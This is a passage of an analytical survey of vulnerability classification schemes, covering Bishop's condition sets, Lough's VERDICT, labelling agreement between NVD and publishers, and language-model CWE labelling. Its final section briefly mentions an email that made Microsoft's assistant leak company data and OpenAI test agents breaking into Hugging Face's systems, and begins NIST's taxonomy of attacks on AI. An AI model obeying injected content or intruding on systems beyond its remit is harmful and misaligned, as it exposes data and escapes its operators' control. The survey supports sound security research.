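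These classes meet the criteria that the schemes for flaws failed to meet. A record has only one value of m, so the classes do not overlap, and the value "infinity" covers every record without a new run. A computer can find m, so two people with the same records will choose the same class without judging anyone's intentions. The classes are also useful, since they show which detectors will work. Sorting attacks by goal would be less useful here, because the last two attacks both read a private file, yet a detector that compares three calls catches only one of them.

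As with Howard's highest level of access, each attack has only one class because the possible answers have an order, which is rare for flaws. An attack may produce several new runs, but if any new run raises an alarm, the shortest is enough to determine whether a given detector will catch the attack.

### The results and their limits

Killourhy and colleagues defined their classes by the distinct anomalies they found in 25 attacks. They ran the attacks against an intrusion detector to confirm which ones it could detect. Their taxonomy predicted better than an attacker-based taxonomy whether the detector would catch a particular attack. They conclude that a defender can learn from the taxonomy that a detector works against a whole class of attacks. Applegate and Stavrou, who describe the great majority of threat taxonomies as centred on the attacker, also single out this ability to predict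 detection.

This is a better kind of evidence than Howard or Krsul offered for their schemes, because the detector's results can show that the taxonomy is wrong. If the detector misses an attack that it should catch according to the attack's class, the designers can't defend the classification by describing the attack from another point of view. But the test used only 25 attacks and one detector, and the classes appear to have been derived from those same attacks, so the result is better evidence of how well the classes fit known attacks than of how well they would fit new ones. The test also measures usefulness more directly than it measures agreement between classifiers. Agreement should be high if a fixed procedure assigns the classes from recorded data, as in the example, but two people could still disagree about whether something in the data is an anomaly.

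It is fair to call this success nearly circular, because a taxonomy of anomalies in some data ought to predict the behaviour of a detector that looks for anomalies in the same data. In the made-up example, the prediction is a short proof. Still, a defender who knows which class an attack belongs to can judge several detectors without running the attack against each of them, and can see that lengthening the runs from two calls to three would help against only some attacks. This reasoning holds only while the detector's decisions depend on the features that define the classes. A detector that raised an alarm only after several anomalies could miss attacks that it would catch under the simple rule.

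The price is that a class no longer belongs to the attack alone. If the sensor in the example also recorded file names, the attack that reads a private file instead of the request would produce something new at its first call, and it would move from the undetectable class to the easiest one. If the program's owners changed it so that it normally read two files before answering, the attack that reads a private file after the request would become invisible to the original sensor. The items that the scheme sorts are really combinations

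(attack, sensor, normal record),

and a change to the sensor or the normal record can change the class. The xterm attack is a likely case. Xterm checks and opens its log as it always does, so a sensor that records only the order of its calls may show nothing unusual, but one that records which files it changes would show the password file.

This matters little to a defender with one monitored system, who knows the sensor and the normal record, but it makes sharing figures difficult. Two response teams with different sensors could both classify the same attack correctly, yet put it in different classes and have no basis for adding their totals.

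The classes also don't help anyone repair the program. The last two attacks in the table could exploit the same missing check on a file name, although one has a detectable trace and the other has none, while two attacks with the same trace might need completely different repairs. For work on the program itself, Krsul reports a scheme that Wenliang Du had begun to develop for software testing. Du first classifies flaws by whether the environment affects a program through one of its internal variables or directly, and then by the source of the influence, such as the network or a file. Each class suggests particular disturbances that a tester can introduce to see whether the program fails. Du's classes, like those of Killourhy and colleagues, correspond to something that a particular person can do, and Krsul uses the scheme to show how a classification's purpose determines its form.

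## Schemes that give a flaw several labels

Krsul had turned some lists of alternatives into separate yes-or-no questions, but his main scheme still tried to give each flaw one place. A year later, in 1999, Bishop dropped that aim. He and Bailey had earlier defined a taxonomy as giving each item a unique place, but he now wrote that a vulnerability can rarely be characterised in exactly one way, and he required schemes to let a flaw belong to several classes.

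### Conditions that must all hold

Bishop wants each class to concern a single property, so that a yes-or-no question decides whether a flaw belongs to it. Under this rule, whether a flaw comes from the code or from the environment becomes two questions, and the answer to both can be yes. The answers must rest on technical details, so he leaves out the programmer's motives, which had caused Landwehr and his colleagues a lot of trouble.

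His basic unit is the "characteristic", a condition that must hold for the vulnerability to exist. He describes each vulnerability by its set of characteristics, and he lists four for the overflow in fingerd.

| Condition | What happens if it does not hold |
|---|---|
| C₁: fingerd does not check the length of the data it copies | The data cannot overflow, and the program carries on as normal |
| C₂: nothing stops the user from altering the return address | The data may overflow, but the program still returns to the right place |
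| C₃: fingerd does not check that the input is a user name or a network address | A name is not a valid series of machine instructions on most Unix systems, so the program crashes and the attacker gains no access |
| C₄: nothing checks whether the words about to run are instructions or data | The attempt to run data causes an error |

The attack works only if all four conditions hold:

C₁ and C₂ and C₃ and C₄.

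C₁ and C₂ are close to two RISOS classes, incomplete parameter validation and violable limit. RISOS made the classifier choose between those classes, but a scheme that allows several labels can assign both.

The change also affects what a count means. Of the 50 flaws in the earlier example, 40 have the label "unchecked input" and 30 have "missing permission check". If each label names a condition that the flaw can't do without, eliminating unchecked input would remove all 40. If each label names a weakness that an attacker could use on its own, it would remove only the 10 to 20 flaws that don't also have the other label. So a scheme with several labels needs to state how the labels combine. MITRE does this for some entries in its catalogue of weakness types. It calls a set of weaknesses a "composite" if they must all be present at the same time to produce an exploitable vulnerability, and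 a "chain" if they must follow one another.

Bishop wanted to find unreported flaws. If several flaws share a condition, removing it disables all of them, including any still unknown. No general procedure can find every vulnerability in every system, because Rice's theorem implies that no single method can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program does. But a tool can search for specific conditions. One condition of the xterm flaw is that an attacker can make a file name refer to a different file, and a scan of the file system's permissions will show where that is possible. Bishop admits that other conditions are harder to check automatically, such as whether a flood of messages can temporarily block a machine.

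### Which conditions belong in the set

The model depends on a hypothesis: "Every vulnerability has a unique, sound characteristic set of minimal size." Bishop calls a set sound if its conditions are independent, meaning that none of them follows from the others. If the hypothesis is true, classification is still unique, but each flaw has one correct set of conditions instead of one correct class. He presents the hypothesis as an open question, and his own examples give some reason to doubt it.

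Bishop lists two conditions for the xterm flaw. There is an interval between checking the file and opening it, and the attacker can change which file the name refers to during that interval. The attack also needs xterm's superuser privileges. Bishop mentions this but leaves it out because xterm had to run that way, although by his definition it is still a condition that must hold. His fingerd list has a similar gap. The attacker has to know roughly where in memory the input will sit in order to send the program there. In 1999 this was easy to take for granted, but operating systems have since begun to randomize their memory layout so that attackers can't know this. Analysts tend to list the conditions they can imagine changing, and that depends on who they are and when they are working.

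One of the listed conditions, C₄, may not be necessary. An attacker who can't run data as instructions can often point the return address at code already in memory, a widely used technique. In that case, the flaw remains after the vendor removes C₄. Bishop's list describes one way to exploit the flaw, and only the conditions that every way shares are necessary for the flaw itself.

Independence is also hard to judge. If an overflow is the only way to reach the return address, then an attacker who can alter the address must have found a missing length check. In that case C₁ follows from C₂, so the set is not sound. Bishop could answer that C₂ concerns a separate safeguard for the address, which the machine might have or lack regardless of what fingerd does. That is a reasonable reading, but his one-line wording leaves both readings open.

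"Minimal size" needs a further restriction, because the conditions for any flaw can be joined into one. The two conditions for xterm, for example, become "there is an interval and the attacker can change the file during it". This condition must hold for the flaw to exist, and it is trivially independent because it is the only member of its set. Bishop can block this only by insisting on his rule that each condition concern exactly one property, but the model has no test for what counts as one property.

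His third example adds two more problems. When machine A opens a connection to machine B, it sends a number X. B replies with its own number, Y, and A confirms by returning Y + 1. An attacker on another machine can send B messages that carry A's address, but B's reply goes to A. The attack therefore works only if the attacker can predict Y and A does not answer B's unexpected reply, since an answer would break off the connection. In the best-known case, the attacker silenced A by flooding it with messages.

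Predictability comes in degrees, however. Bishop notes that if Y is hard to predict, the attacker has to guess, so removing the condition makes success unlikely but not impossible. A yes-or-no answer therefore depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose. The other problem is the point of view. For the flooded machine, the condition is that too many messages can block its ports for some time, but for the attacker, blocking them is only one way of keeping A silent. Bishop provisionally proposes giving every vulnerability three sets, one for each point of view, and says that the matter needs more study.

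The same program can also have different sets on different machines. On some systems ordinary text is a valid series of instructions, so checking the form of the input would not help. The set then omits C₃ and has three conditions instead of four. Killourhy and colleagues accepted the same kind of dependence when they made an attack's class depend on the sensor.

### How much the flaws have in common

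Bishop proposes to measure how alike two flaws are by counting the conditions they share. He calls two flaws "n units apart" if they have n conditions in common, which turns distance upside down. By this measure fingerd is four units from itself, and two flaws with nothing in common are zero units apart. A more natural distance between sets A and B counts the conditions that belong to only one of them:

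|A \ B| + |B \ A|.

The distance from fingerd to itself is then 0, and the distance between the three-condition and four-condition versions is 1.

The model's practical value depends on how much flaws share conditions. With k conditions there are 2ᵏ − 1 different non-empty sets, so ten conditions could in principle describe 1,023 flaws. Checking a system for ten conditions would take much less work than checking it for a thousand flaws. Bishop warns that not every combination produces a vulnerability, and he lists as an open question whether there really are fewer conditions than flaws. His own three examples, the fingerd, xterm and connection attacks, have eight conditions in total, not counting the extra one for the flooded machine, and no two attacks share any. He chose the examples to illustrate different kinds of flaw, so they are weak evidence about larger collections.

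A project at the University of California, Davis, was funded to answer the question. According to the grant database Grantome, it received $240,000 for 2003 to 2006 and planned to examine flaws in open source programs and determine the exact conditions for exploiting each. It aimed to find out whether every vulnerability has a unique smallest set of conditions, whether vulnerabilities share conditions, and whether there are fewer conditions than vulnerabilities once the collection is large enough.

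### A tree of conditions

Under the schemes of the 1970s, the fingerd flaw changed class as its description became more abstract. Bishop thought that labels based on conditions would be more stable, and gave as an example PATH, the setting that lists where a Unix system looks for programs. A program may fail to reset PATH before it starts another program. More generally, it fails to reset the environment in which the other program will run. More generally still, the new process starts with the wrong protection domain. Each description implies the broader one after it, so a flaw with the narrow label also has the broad ones.

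A set that contains all three descriptions conflicts with the requirement of independence, because two of them follow from the third. Arranging the conditions as a tree solves the problem, because the classifier records only the most specific condition that applies and reads the broader ones off the branch above it.

Engle, Whalen and colleagues (2006), in *Tree Approach to Vulnerability Classification*, a Davis technical report that Bishop co-wrote, organised conditions in this way, in a tree with different levels of abstraction. They say that vulnerabilities can fall into several classes "without ambiguity". This is plausible if it means that analysts do not have to choose between classes that both apply. A tree can also turn some disagreements into differences of detail. If one analyst records that a program did not reset PATH and another records that it did not reset its environment,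 their labels are on the same branch, and the second is only less specific.

The tree helps less when analysts choose different branches. An attacker can usually exploit an unreset PATH only if the program also calls another program by its bare name, without its directory. An analyst who blames the environment and one who blames the bare name have each found a necessary condition. The complete answer includes both conditions, but each analyst has to think of both to reach it.

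In the same year, the Davis group described a more basic difficulty. In *A Practical Formalism for Vulnerability Comparison*, Engle, Whalen and colleagues (2006) report that ambiguous or conflicting notions of security, policy, vulnerabilities and exploits were a significant obstacle to building a classification. They respond with formal definitions that concentrate on vulnerabilities and policy violations that occur while a program runs. The 1999 paper shows why such definitions were needed. Bishop defines a characteristic as a condition of a vulnerability, but introduces the conditions for impersonating machine A as the characteristics of "this attack". If the fingerd vulnerability is the missing length check, its set of characteristics might contain only C₁. The other conditions explain why that mistake lets someone take over the machine.

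Policy matters in the same way. A form check on fingerd's input would still let an attacker crash the program. Bishop counts the check as preventing a security breach, but at a site whose policy requires the service to stay available, the crash is also a breach.

In *A Model for Vulnerability Analysis and Classification* (2008), Engle and Bishop later built a new framework on well-defined layers of abstraction and presented results for buffer overflows. Restricting the results to one kind of flaw makes sense because the relevant layers and safeguards are much the same across overflows.

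### Lough's four conditions

Bishop's list of conditions could grow with every new flaw, but Lough's doctoral dissertation at Virginia Tech, *A Taxonomy of Computer Attacks with Applications to Wireless Networks* (2001), reduced it to four. Lough argued that most successful attacks exploited the same errors that had troubled computer systems for thirty years. Designers relied on obsolete assumptions and added security as an afterthought. He therefore combined the lists, charts and taxonomies of attacks published over those thirty years and looked for what they had in common.

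The result is VERDICT, short for Validation Exposure Randomness Deallocation Improper Conditions Taxonomy. The four conditions are, roughly:

- improper validation: the system does not properly check data, identities or permissions;
- improper exposure: the system leaves information or some part of itself open to people who should not reach it;
- improper randomness: a value that should be hard to guess is predictable;
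- improper deallocation: information stays behind after the system has finished with it.

Two of VERDICT's four names, validation and deallocation, nearly repeat "improper validation" and "improper deallocation or deletion" in Neumann's version of the Protection Analysis list. Exposure resembles the RISOS class for implicit sharing of data. Neither list has a class for randomness, which fits attacks like the one that depends on predicting Y. Simmons, Ellis and Shiva call VERDICT an attack-centric taxonomy, though all four names describe flaws in the system under attack.

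Lough applied the scheme to IEEE 802.11, the standard for wireless local networks, and found numerous vulnerabilities. One involves the message that a laptop or a wireless access point sends to end their connection. The original standard gave the laptop no way to check who had sent this message, so an attacker within radio range could forge one using the access point's address and disconnect the laptop. By repeating the forgery, the attacker could keep the laptop off the network. Another weakness let an attacker repeatedly reserve the shared radio channel, making everyone else wait.

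The forged message clearly involves improper validation. It may also involve improper exposure, because the attacker needs the two machines' addresses, which travel unencrypted through the air. Whether this exposure is improper is debatable, since a network needs readable addresses to deliver anything.

Lough claims that VERDICT is "broadly applicable, simpler, and more complete" than earlier schemes, and that all computer attacks can be broken into its conditions. Of Howard's criteria, these claims cover exhaustiveness and some of the qualities that make a scheme acceptable and useful. They don't include mutual exclusiveness, and nothing in the names of the four conditions suggests it.

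The boldest of these claims is that the scheme is complete. None of the four category names mentions timing, although RISOS, Protection Analysis, Landwehr's scheme and Aslam's all had a class for errors of sequence or synchronization. The xterm flaw can still count as improper validation, because xterm's check no longer applied to the file it opened. A flood of e-mail that fills a disk can also count, on the ground that the system should have limited what it accepted. Most security failures involve something that somebody could have checked, so a broad enough notion of validation makes the scheme nearly exhaustive. But the label would then cover fingerd, xterm and the forged wireless message alike, and give little guidance on repairs.

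The wireless results are better evidence of usefulness, because they concern a protocol that the older lists did not describe. Other researchers later presented attacks based on both weaknesses. It is harder to tell how much the four conditions helped, since a careful reader of the standard might have noticed an unchecked message without them.

### Turning combinations into classes

A scheme that gives a flaw several labels can still have mutually exclusive classes if each combination of labels is its own class. Four yes-or-no conditions, for example, give 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of answers, 15 of which include at least one "yes". Every flaw has exactly one of the 16 combinations. A flaw with improper validation alone is therefore in a different class from one with both improper validation and improper exposure.

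This even satisfies the definition Bishop and Bailey used in 1996, since a row of yes-or-no answers is a tuple. Any scheme with several labels can meet it this way, as long as each question has one right answer.

For counting, the gain is real. Suppose the team with 50 flaws publishes the patterns.

| Labels | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Unchecked input only | 15 |
| Missing permission check only | 5 |
| Both | 25 |
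| Neither | 5 |

The rows add up to 50, and a reader can calculate the 40 and the 30 from them, but can't work out the rows from those two numbers. Howard could have classified results the same way. Using the fifteen combinations of his four kinds of result would have given 419 entries for 419 incidents, instead of 718. The attacker who deleted every file would have gone under the combination of corruption and denial of service, with no need to choose between them.

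But the number of classes roughly doubles with each new condition. Fourteen conditions allow 16,383 non-empty combinations. Krsul's database of 210 flaws could fill at most 210 of these, or about 1.3 per cent, and many classes would hold a single flaw. This is close to giving every flaw its own class, which would be useless. To learn anything general, the analyst has to go back to counting single conditions, which overlap.

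### Agreement on every label

Combinations also make repeatability harder to achieve. Suppose that two people classify the same flaws, that they agree on each question 90 per cent of the time, and that agreement on one question makes agreement on another no more or less likely. With k questions, the chance that they agree on the whole pattern is

0.9ᵏ.

| Number of yes-or-no questions | Agreement on the whole pattern |
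|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 14 | 23% |

For classifiers to agree on the whole pattern of answers 90 per cent of the time, they would need to agree on each question about 97.4 per cent of the time if there are four questions, and more than 99 per cent of the time if there are fourteen.

Treating the disagreements as independent is a simplification. If the two people disagree mainly about a few obscure flaws, more of their whole patterns will match than if the disagreements were independent. With 90 per cent agreement on each question, anywhere from 60 to 90 per cent of whole patterns could match if there are four questions, and from zero to 90 per cent if there are fourteen.

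A single label doesn't always produce better agreement than several, despite these figures. Suppose a flaw plainly satisfies two conditions, both classifiers see this, and the scheme makes them choose one without giving a rule. If each picks at random, they choose the same label only half the time, even though they agree on the facts. Letting them record both conditions removes this source of disagreement, and 66 per cent agreement on four questions is better than half. For a flaw that obviously satisfies one condition and might satisfy three others, a single label will probably produce better agreement, because the classifiers don't have to decide whether the doubtful conditions apply.

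Requiring whole patterns of labels to match is also a strict measure of agreement. If one person records validation and exposure, and the other records validation and randomness, their patterns don't match, even though they agree on two of the four questions, that validation applies and that deallocation doesn't. Someone looking up all the validation flaws will find this one whichever person classified it, so for that use the right measure is agreement on each label separately.

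Raw percentage agreement can still mislead. Suppose there are fourteen labels, each of which fits about one flaw in twenty, and two people assign them at random at that rate. For any one label, both will assign it to 0.25 per cent of flaws and both will omit it from 90.25 per cent, so they agree on 90.5 per cent by chance alone. They will choose the same set of labels for about 25 per cent of flaws, almost always because neither has assigned any. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about zero for each label.

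A scheme can therefore meet a criterion for single labels and fail it for combinations of labels, or the reverse. Each of fourteen labels may be reasonably repeatable even though the labels overlap. Their 16,383 combinations may be exclusive, but two people may rarely choose the same one. A designer who claims exclusiveness for the combinations has to measure repeatability on the combinations too.

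## How consistently published vulnerabilities are labelled by type

Howard classified his incidents alone, and Krsul did not compare different people's classifications, so neither could say how often someone else would choose the same classes. Public vulnerability records allow that comparison on a large scale, because two organisations often label the same record using the same list of types.

### The list and the people who apply it

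Published vulnerabilities are labelled with types from MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), CWE has over 900 types at four levels, from abstract "pillars" through classes and bases to specific "variants". Each vulnerability's record comes from a companion list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each reported flaw a number. The organisation that publishes a record, often the software's maker or a security company, can attach one or more CWE types to it. Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then read the record's description and linked public pages and choose types themselves from a simplified subset of 130. A second analyst reviews the choice.

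MITRE tells everyone who assigns types to name a flaw's root cause, not its consequences, and to use the most specific type that fits. These instructions set a point of view and a level of abstraction, which the schemes Bishop and Bailey tested did not do. MITRE also marks types to avoid, mostly because they are too abstract.

*The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration* (Martin, Christey and Jarzombek, 2005) proposed a common language for the causes of vulnerabilities and a standard for measuring tools that search code for them, so that a buyer could compare two tools by the types each one finds. Its stated objectives include the broadest possible coverage and definitions that "adequately describe and differentiate" the types, which correspond roughly to Howard's criteria that a taxonomy be exhaustive and unambiguous. They do not include making the types mutually exclusive, and the draft list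 of 290 types already had both "cross-site scripting" and "basic XSS", a narrower form of it.

Many records lack a second label, and some have none. In *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* (2026), Mosievskiy collected 336,777 records from 1999 to 2026 and removed duplicates and those with insufficient descriptions. Of the 318,979 that remained, 74,113, or 23 per cent, had no CWE type in NVD. Publishers supplied a type for 53 per cent of the records in MITRE's 2024 dataset and 67 per cent in its 2025 dataset. NVD has fallen behind since its contract for analysts lapsed in February 2024. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) puts its backlog at about 13,000 records in June 2024 and over 27,000 at the end of 2025. According to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring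 in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), NVD now marks some records "Not Scheduled". For these, the publisher's label may be the only one.

### NVD's comparison with the publishers

NVD compares the types it assigns with those each publisher assigns, using the publisher's last 40 records with CWE information. The rules in NVD's *How We Assess Acceptance Levels* are fairly generous. A publisher's choice counts as a match if it is a more specific version of NVD's type and is not in NVD's subset. NVD ignores any additional types from the publisher and leaves out records for which its own analysts found too little information or no suitable type.

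NVD's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026) lists every pair of labels for VulnCheck, a security company that publishes many records. It reports 25 matches out of 42 labels, but stricter rules give much lower figures for the same list.

| What counts as agreement | Agreement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NVD's rule | 25 of 42 labels | 59.5% |
| Both chose the same type | 17 of 42 labels | 40.5% |
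| Both chose the same complete set of types for a record | 10 of 40 records | 25% |

In the eight near-matches, the two labels differ in level of detail. For CVE-2020-37132, for example, VulnCheck chose stack-based buffer overflow (CWE-121) and NVD chose out-of-bounds write (CWE-787), a broader type that covers it. NVD's analysts could not have chosen CWE-121, because the subset of CWE they use doesn't include it.

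Chance explains little of the agreement. If each side had shuffled its labels among the records at random, about 4 per cent would have matched under NVD's rule. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is about 0.58.

The score in the last row of the table is so low partly because VulnCheck gave more than one type for six of the 40 records, while NVD did so for only two. For CVE-2026-43573, VulnCheck listed both server-side request forgery (an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf) and missing authorization. NVD listed only the forgery, and NVD's rule counts this as a match. For CVE-2026-42439, VulnCheck listed only missing authorization and NVD listed only the forgery, which counts as a complete mismatch. If both types also apply to the second flaw, VulnCheck and NVD may not disagree about any fact.

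For most of the 17 mismatches, NVD says a more specific type was available, but that describes some of them poorly. For example, neither type chosen for CVE-2016-20054 is a more specific version of the other. VulnCheck chose cross-site scripting (an attacker gets a script to run in another visitor's browser), and NVD chose cross-site request forgery (another site makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor did not intend).

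Other publishers match NVD more often. NVD's *CWE Statistics for Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) U.S. Civilian Government* (2025) gives 19 matches out of 22 labels, or 86.4 per cent, for CISA. NVD's *CWE Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 03/01/2025* (2025) gives 36 out of 40 for the code-hosting company GitHub, but the 8 March edition gives 33 and the 10 April edition gives 35. The fall from 90 to 82.5 per cent in a week more likely reflects the small samples than a change in GitHub's practice. Even if the 40 records were a random sample, 35 matches would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 74 to 95 per cent.

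These figures are also weak evidence of how consistently two people would label a record independently. NVD has displayed the publisher's types beside its own since 2019, and if its analysts look at them before choosing, some of the agreement comes from copying. NVD publishes a label only after a second analyst has reviewed it, so the published label doesn't show how often the first and second analysts agreed.

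The inspector general's staff ran an independent test only on severity scores. Their evaluators gave consistent scores just 12 per cent of the time, although the scoring standard is well defined. NIST replied that NVD's analysts receive several months of training and that someone double-checks every score. The 12 per cent figure does not apply to type labels, because a severity score combines several judgements, but the test does show how much people without that training can disagree when they apply clear written rules.

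### Labels against the code

Two parties who read the same vague description may agree on the wrong type. Nong, Du and colleagues (*How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels*, 2026) therefore checked NVD's labels against the code. They used 15,556 records from 2017 to 2026 on flaws in open-source programs, all with public fixes. One language model read the description, the fix and the surrounding code, and chose from the 842 types that MITRE allows for labelling. When its choice differed from the NVD label, a second model judged whether that label was defensible.

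| Outcome | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model and NVD have the same type | 7,732 | 49.70% |
| The two types overlap, and both are defensible | 3,890 | 25.01% |
| The types differ, but each fits a reasonable reading | 990 | 6.36% |
| The evidence contradicts the label in NVD | 564 | 3.63% |
| The label in NVD is right and the model is wrong | 2,380 | 15.30% |

Counting near-matches as agreement raises the rate from about 50 to 81 per cent. The method lowers the exact rate, because about 16 per cent of the records have a type that MITRE discourages or prohibits for labelling, such as "improper input validation", and the model was not allowed to choose any of these. Without those records, exact agreement is about 59 per cent.

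The two authors checked the 564 contradictions by hand and confirmed 434 of them, or 2.8 per cent of all the records. They agreed well on which labels were wrong (kappa 0.87). The true error rate is probably somewhat higher, because the second model misses some wrong labels. When Nong and colleagues tested it on 50 labels that they knew to be wrong, it detected 42. Its instructions are also lenient, because it must accept a mismatch whenever the first model's type has clear support, before it considers whether the NVD label is wrong.

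MITRE advises labelling vulnerabilities by root cause, but Nong and colleagues accept some labels that name a consequence as defensible alternatives. Confusing consequence with root cause is still the most common pattern among the confirmed errors, at 23.1 per cent. In one case, a program encrypted messages with random numbers that could repeat, and a repeat would let an attacker recover a key and forge messages. NVD labelled this "exposure of sensitive information", which describes what the attacker gains. Nong and colleagues say the correct label is the one for reusing such a number. Whether a consequence label is defensible depends on how well the evidence supports it, which is a matter of judgement.

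Agreement depends heavily on the type. The exact match rate was 89 per cent for cross-site scripting and 84 per cent for SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. These flaws have standard names that writers of descriptions already use. The rate was only 26 per cent for "incorrect authorization", and the model was wrong for 40 per cent of those records. "Use after free", in which a program uses memory it has already given up, had an exact match rate of 22 per cent, but the rate rose to 93 per cent when near-matches were counted. People seem to recognise this flaw easily and differ mainly over how specific a type to give it.

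Match rates also vary by publisher. Exact matches made up 84 per cent of records from Wordfence, a WordPress security company, and 39 per cent of those from Red Hat, which makes Linux software, probably in part because the two publish different kinds of flaws. Among GitHub's records, 46 per cent had exact matches and 79 per cent had defensible labels, although GitHub's rate of agreement with NVD is usually above 80 per cent. NVD's more generous rule explains some of the difference. Another likely reason is that GitHub and NVD work largely from the same description, while the model also used the code.

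### A record with two labels

CVE-2024-25618 concerns a program that lets people log in through outside services. When someone logs in this way, the program looks for an existing account with the same e-mail address and attaches the new login to it. An attacker who can get an outside service to report a victim's address can therefore take over the victim's account.

The publisher labelled this "improper authentication" (CWE-287), and NVD labelled it "missing authentication for critical function" (CWE-306). CWE-306 is for programs that don't authenticate the user at all, but here the outside service does check who the person is. The flaw is that the program trusts an e-mail address to connect that person to an account. Nong and colleagues conclude that the publisher was right. NVD seems to have followed the instruction to be specific, since CWE-306 is directly below CWE-287 in the CWE hierarchy.

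NVD's label looks more like an error than a different view of the same flaw, and the pressure to choose a specific type may have contributed to it. The label has some basis from the side of the existing account, because nobody asks the newcomer to prove that the account is theirs, so the step that attaches the login has no authentication of its own. That describes the danger reasonably well, but it stretches the label's definition, since the program refuses anyone whom the outside service has not authenticated.

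These two labels count as a match in some studies but not in others. They don't match under NVD's own rule, because both types are in its subset and NVD could have chosen either. Some researchers count a type and the one directly above it as a match, and under that rule the publisher's cautious label would match NVD's mistaken one.

### Language models as classifiers

Mosievskiy had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, label all 318,979 records for about $395. The model assigned each record one of 205 types based only on its description. Among the 244,866 records that already had a type in NVD, the model's type matched NVD's for 73.1 per cent. Under the parent-and-child rule, which also accepts types directly above or below each other, agreement rose to 84.5 per cent. Mosievskiy attributes most of the remaining disagreements to NVD's use of generic types, descriptions that fit several types,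 and errors in NVD, such as labelling a clear SQL injection as cross-site scripting.

That 73 per cent is much higher than the 50 per cent that Nong and colleagues report, although both studies used language models. Mosievskiy's model had fewer types to choose from and was given no code, and Nong and colleagues studied only open-source flaws with a public repair. Mosievskiy's model also used the same descriptions as NVD's analysts, so misleading wording could have affected both in the same way. The higher figure is therefore better evidence that the labels follow from the descriptions than that they are correct.

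Models also differ from each other in how they label vulnerabilities. Nong and colleagues gave several systems the same 100 records, all with NVD labels that two of the researchers had judged clearly right.

| System | Exact match | With near-matches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, one question | 46% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one question | 74% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, gathering evidence and comparing candidate types in steps | 85% | 92% |

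The same small model went from 46 to 85 per cent when it could gather more evidence and compare the types one by one. The test was probably easier than everyday labelling because it used only records with clear labels. Nong and colleagues also fixed the models' versions and settings so that the same input should give the same answer. This covers one part of repeatability, whether a classifier gives the same label at different times, but the table shows that changing the model or procedure can still change the label.

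A model trained on NVD's labels is a poor check on them, because it also learns any consistent mistakes the analysts make. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect predictions for types such as cross-site scripting and SQL injection, and weaker ones for rarer types and general descriptions. High scores in such tests show that a model can reproduce NVD's labels, not that the labels are correct. In Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026), MITRE's CWE lead warns that models trained on abstract or incorrect labels tend to reproduce them "just faster and at scale".

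MITRE has used a language model more cautiously, to suggest types that publishers can accept or reject. MITRE's reviewers did not always choose the suggested type, but in some cases found it a useful starting point. The model sometimes identified technical details in linked pages that a person short of time would probably have missed.

### Labels that change, and what happens to the counts

MITRE's largest recent review of labels was for its 2025 list of the most dangerous vulnerability types. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), automated checks flagged 9,468 of 39,080 records, or 24 per cent, because their assigned types were too abstract, often misused, or different from what keywords in the description suggested. MITRE asked the publishers to review these records and received answers on 2,459. Some answers corrected the label and others confirmed it, but MITRE doesn't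 say how many did each, so the share of labels that changed can't be calculated from them. The flagged share isn't an error rate, because MITRE describes its keyword list as imperfect.

Later changes can also make a record worse. CVE-2024-42477 had the correct type, an out-of-bounds read, when its publisher released it on 12 August 2024. Three days later, NVD added "memory leak", the term for memory that a program fails to release. According to Nong and colleagues, the flaw lets an attacker read memory, but the program doesn't fail to release any. The wrong label was still there after a revision in April 2026. Anyone who downloads only the current record sees both types and can't tell that one was added later.

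Extra labels distort totals even when they are correct. MITRE found that one publisher, with 1,884 of the flagged records, often listed both a specific type and the broader type above it. Each such record counted twice, so MITRE removed the broader types before ranking. Totals also depend on whether a broad type's count includes the records of all the more specific types below it. CWE-269, "improper privilege management", had 219 records in the 2025 data, but would have had 633 under MITRE's earlier method, which included those records. It fell out of the top 25 for 2025, and MITRE says the larger total would probably have kept it there.

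In 2023 MITRE published a grouping of all CWE entries into 22 categories, which its *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2025) describes as mutually exclusive and intended partly for tracking trends. Each type belongs to one category, so a record that lists a type and a narrower version of it will usually count once, if the analyst counts records rather than labels. But because the grouping sorts types rather than vulnerabilities, a record with two unrelated types can still fall into two categories, and a record with the wrong type can fall into the wrong one. In 80.5 per cent of the errors that Nong and colleagues confirmed, the wrong type and the correct type belonged to different families in another CWE grouping, so broader categories would not remove most of these errors.

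## Two AI incidents under current AI failure taxonomies

Most CWE types name a mistake that an analyst can look for in a program's code. When a language model does something harmful, the code around it may contain no such mistake, so several organisations have published separate taxonomies for AI systems. Bishop and Bailey's test also works on these taxonomies. It involves describing a publicly well-documented failure from several points of view and checking whether its class stays the same. The classes of the xterm and fingerd flaws changed under this test.

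Two incidents are suitable for testing these taxonomies. In 2025, researchers found that an e-mail could make Microsoft's office assistant leak company data. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An agent is a program that lets a language model choose and carry out a series of actions, such as running code or opening web pages.

### Four schemes and their purposes

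Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort deliberate attacks on AI systems. NIST publishes their taxonomy to give standards writers and security teams a common language. For generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), it groups attacks mainly by the attacker's goal:

- availability breakdown: stopping other people from using the system;
- integrity violation: making the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what it should;
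- privacy compromise: getting at restricted information in the system or within its reach;
- misuse enablement: getting round the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

An index adds a fifth heading for supply chain attacks, which work through models or other components that a developer gets from somebody else.

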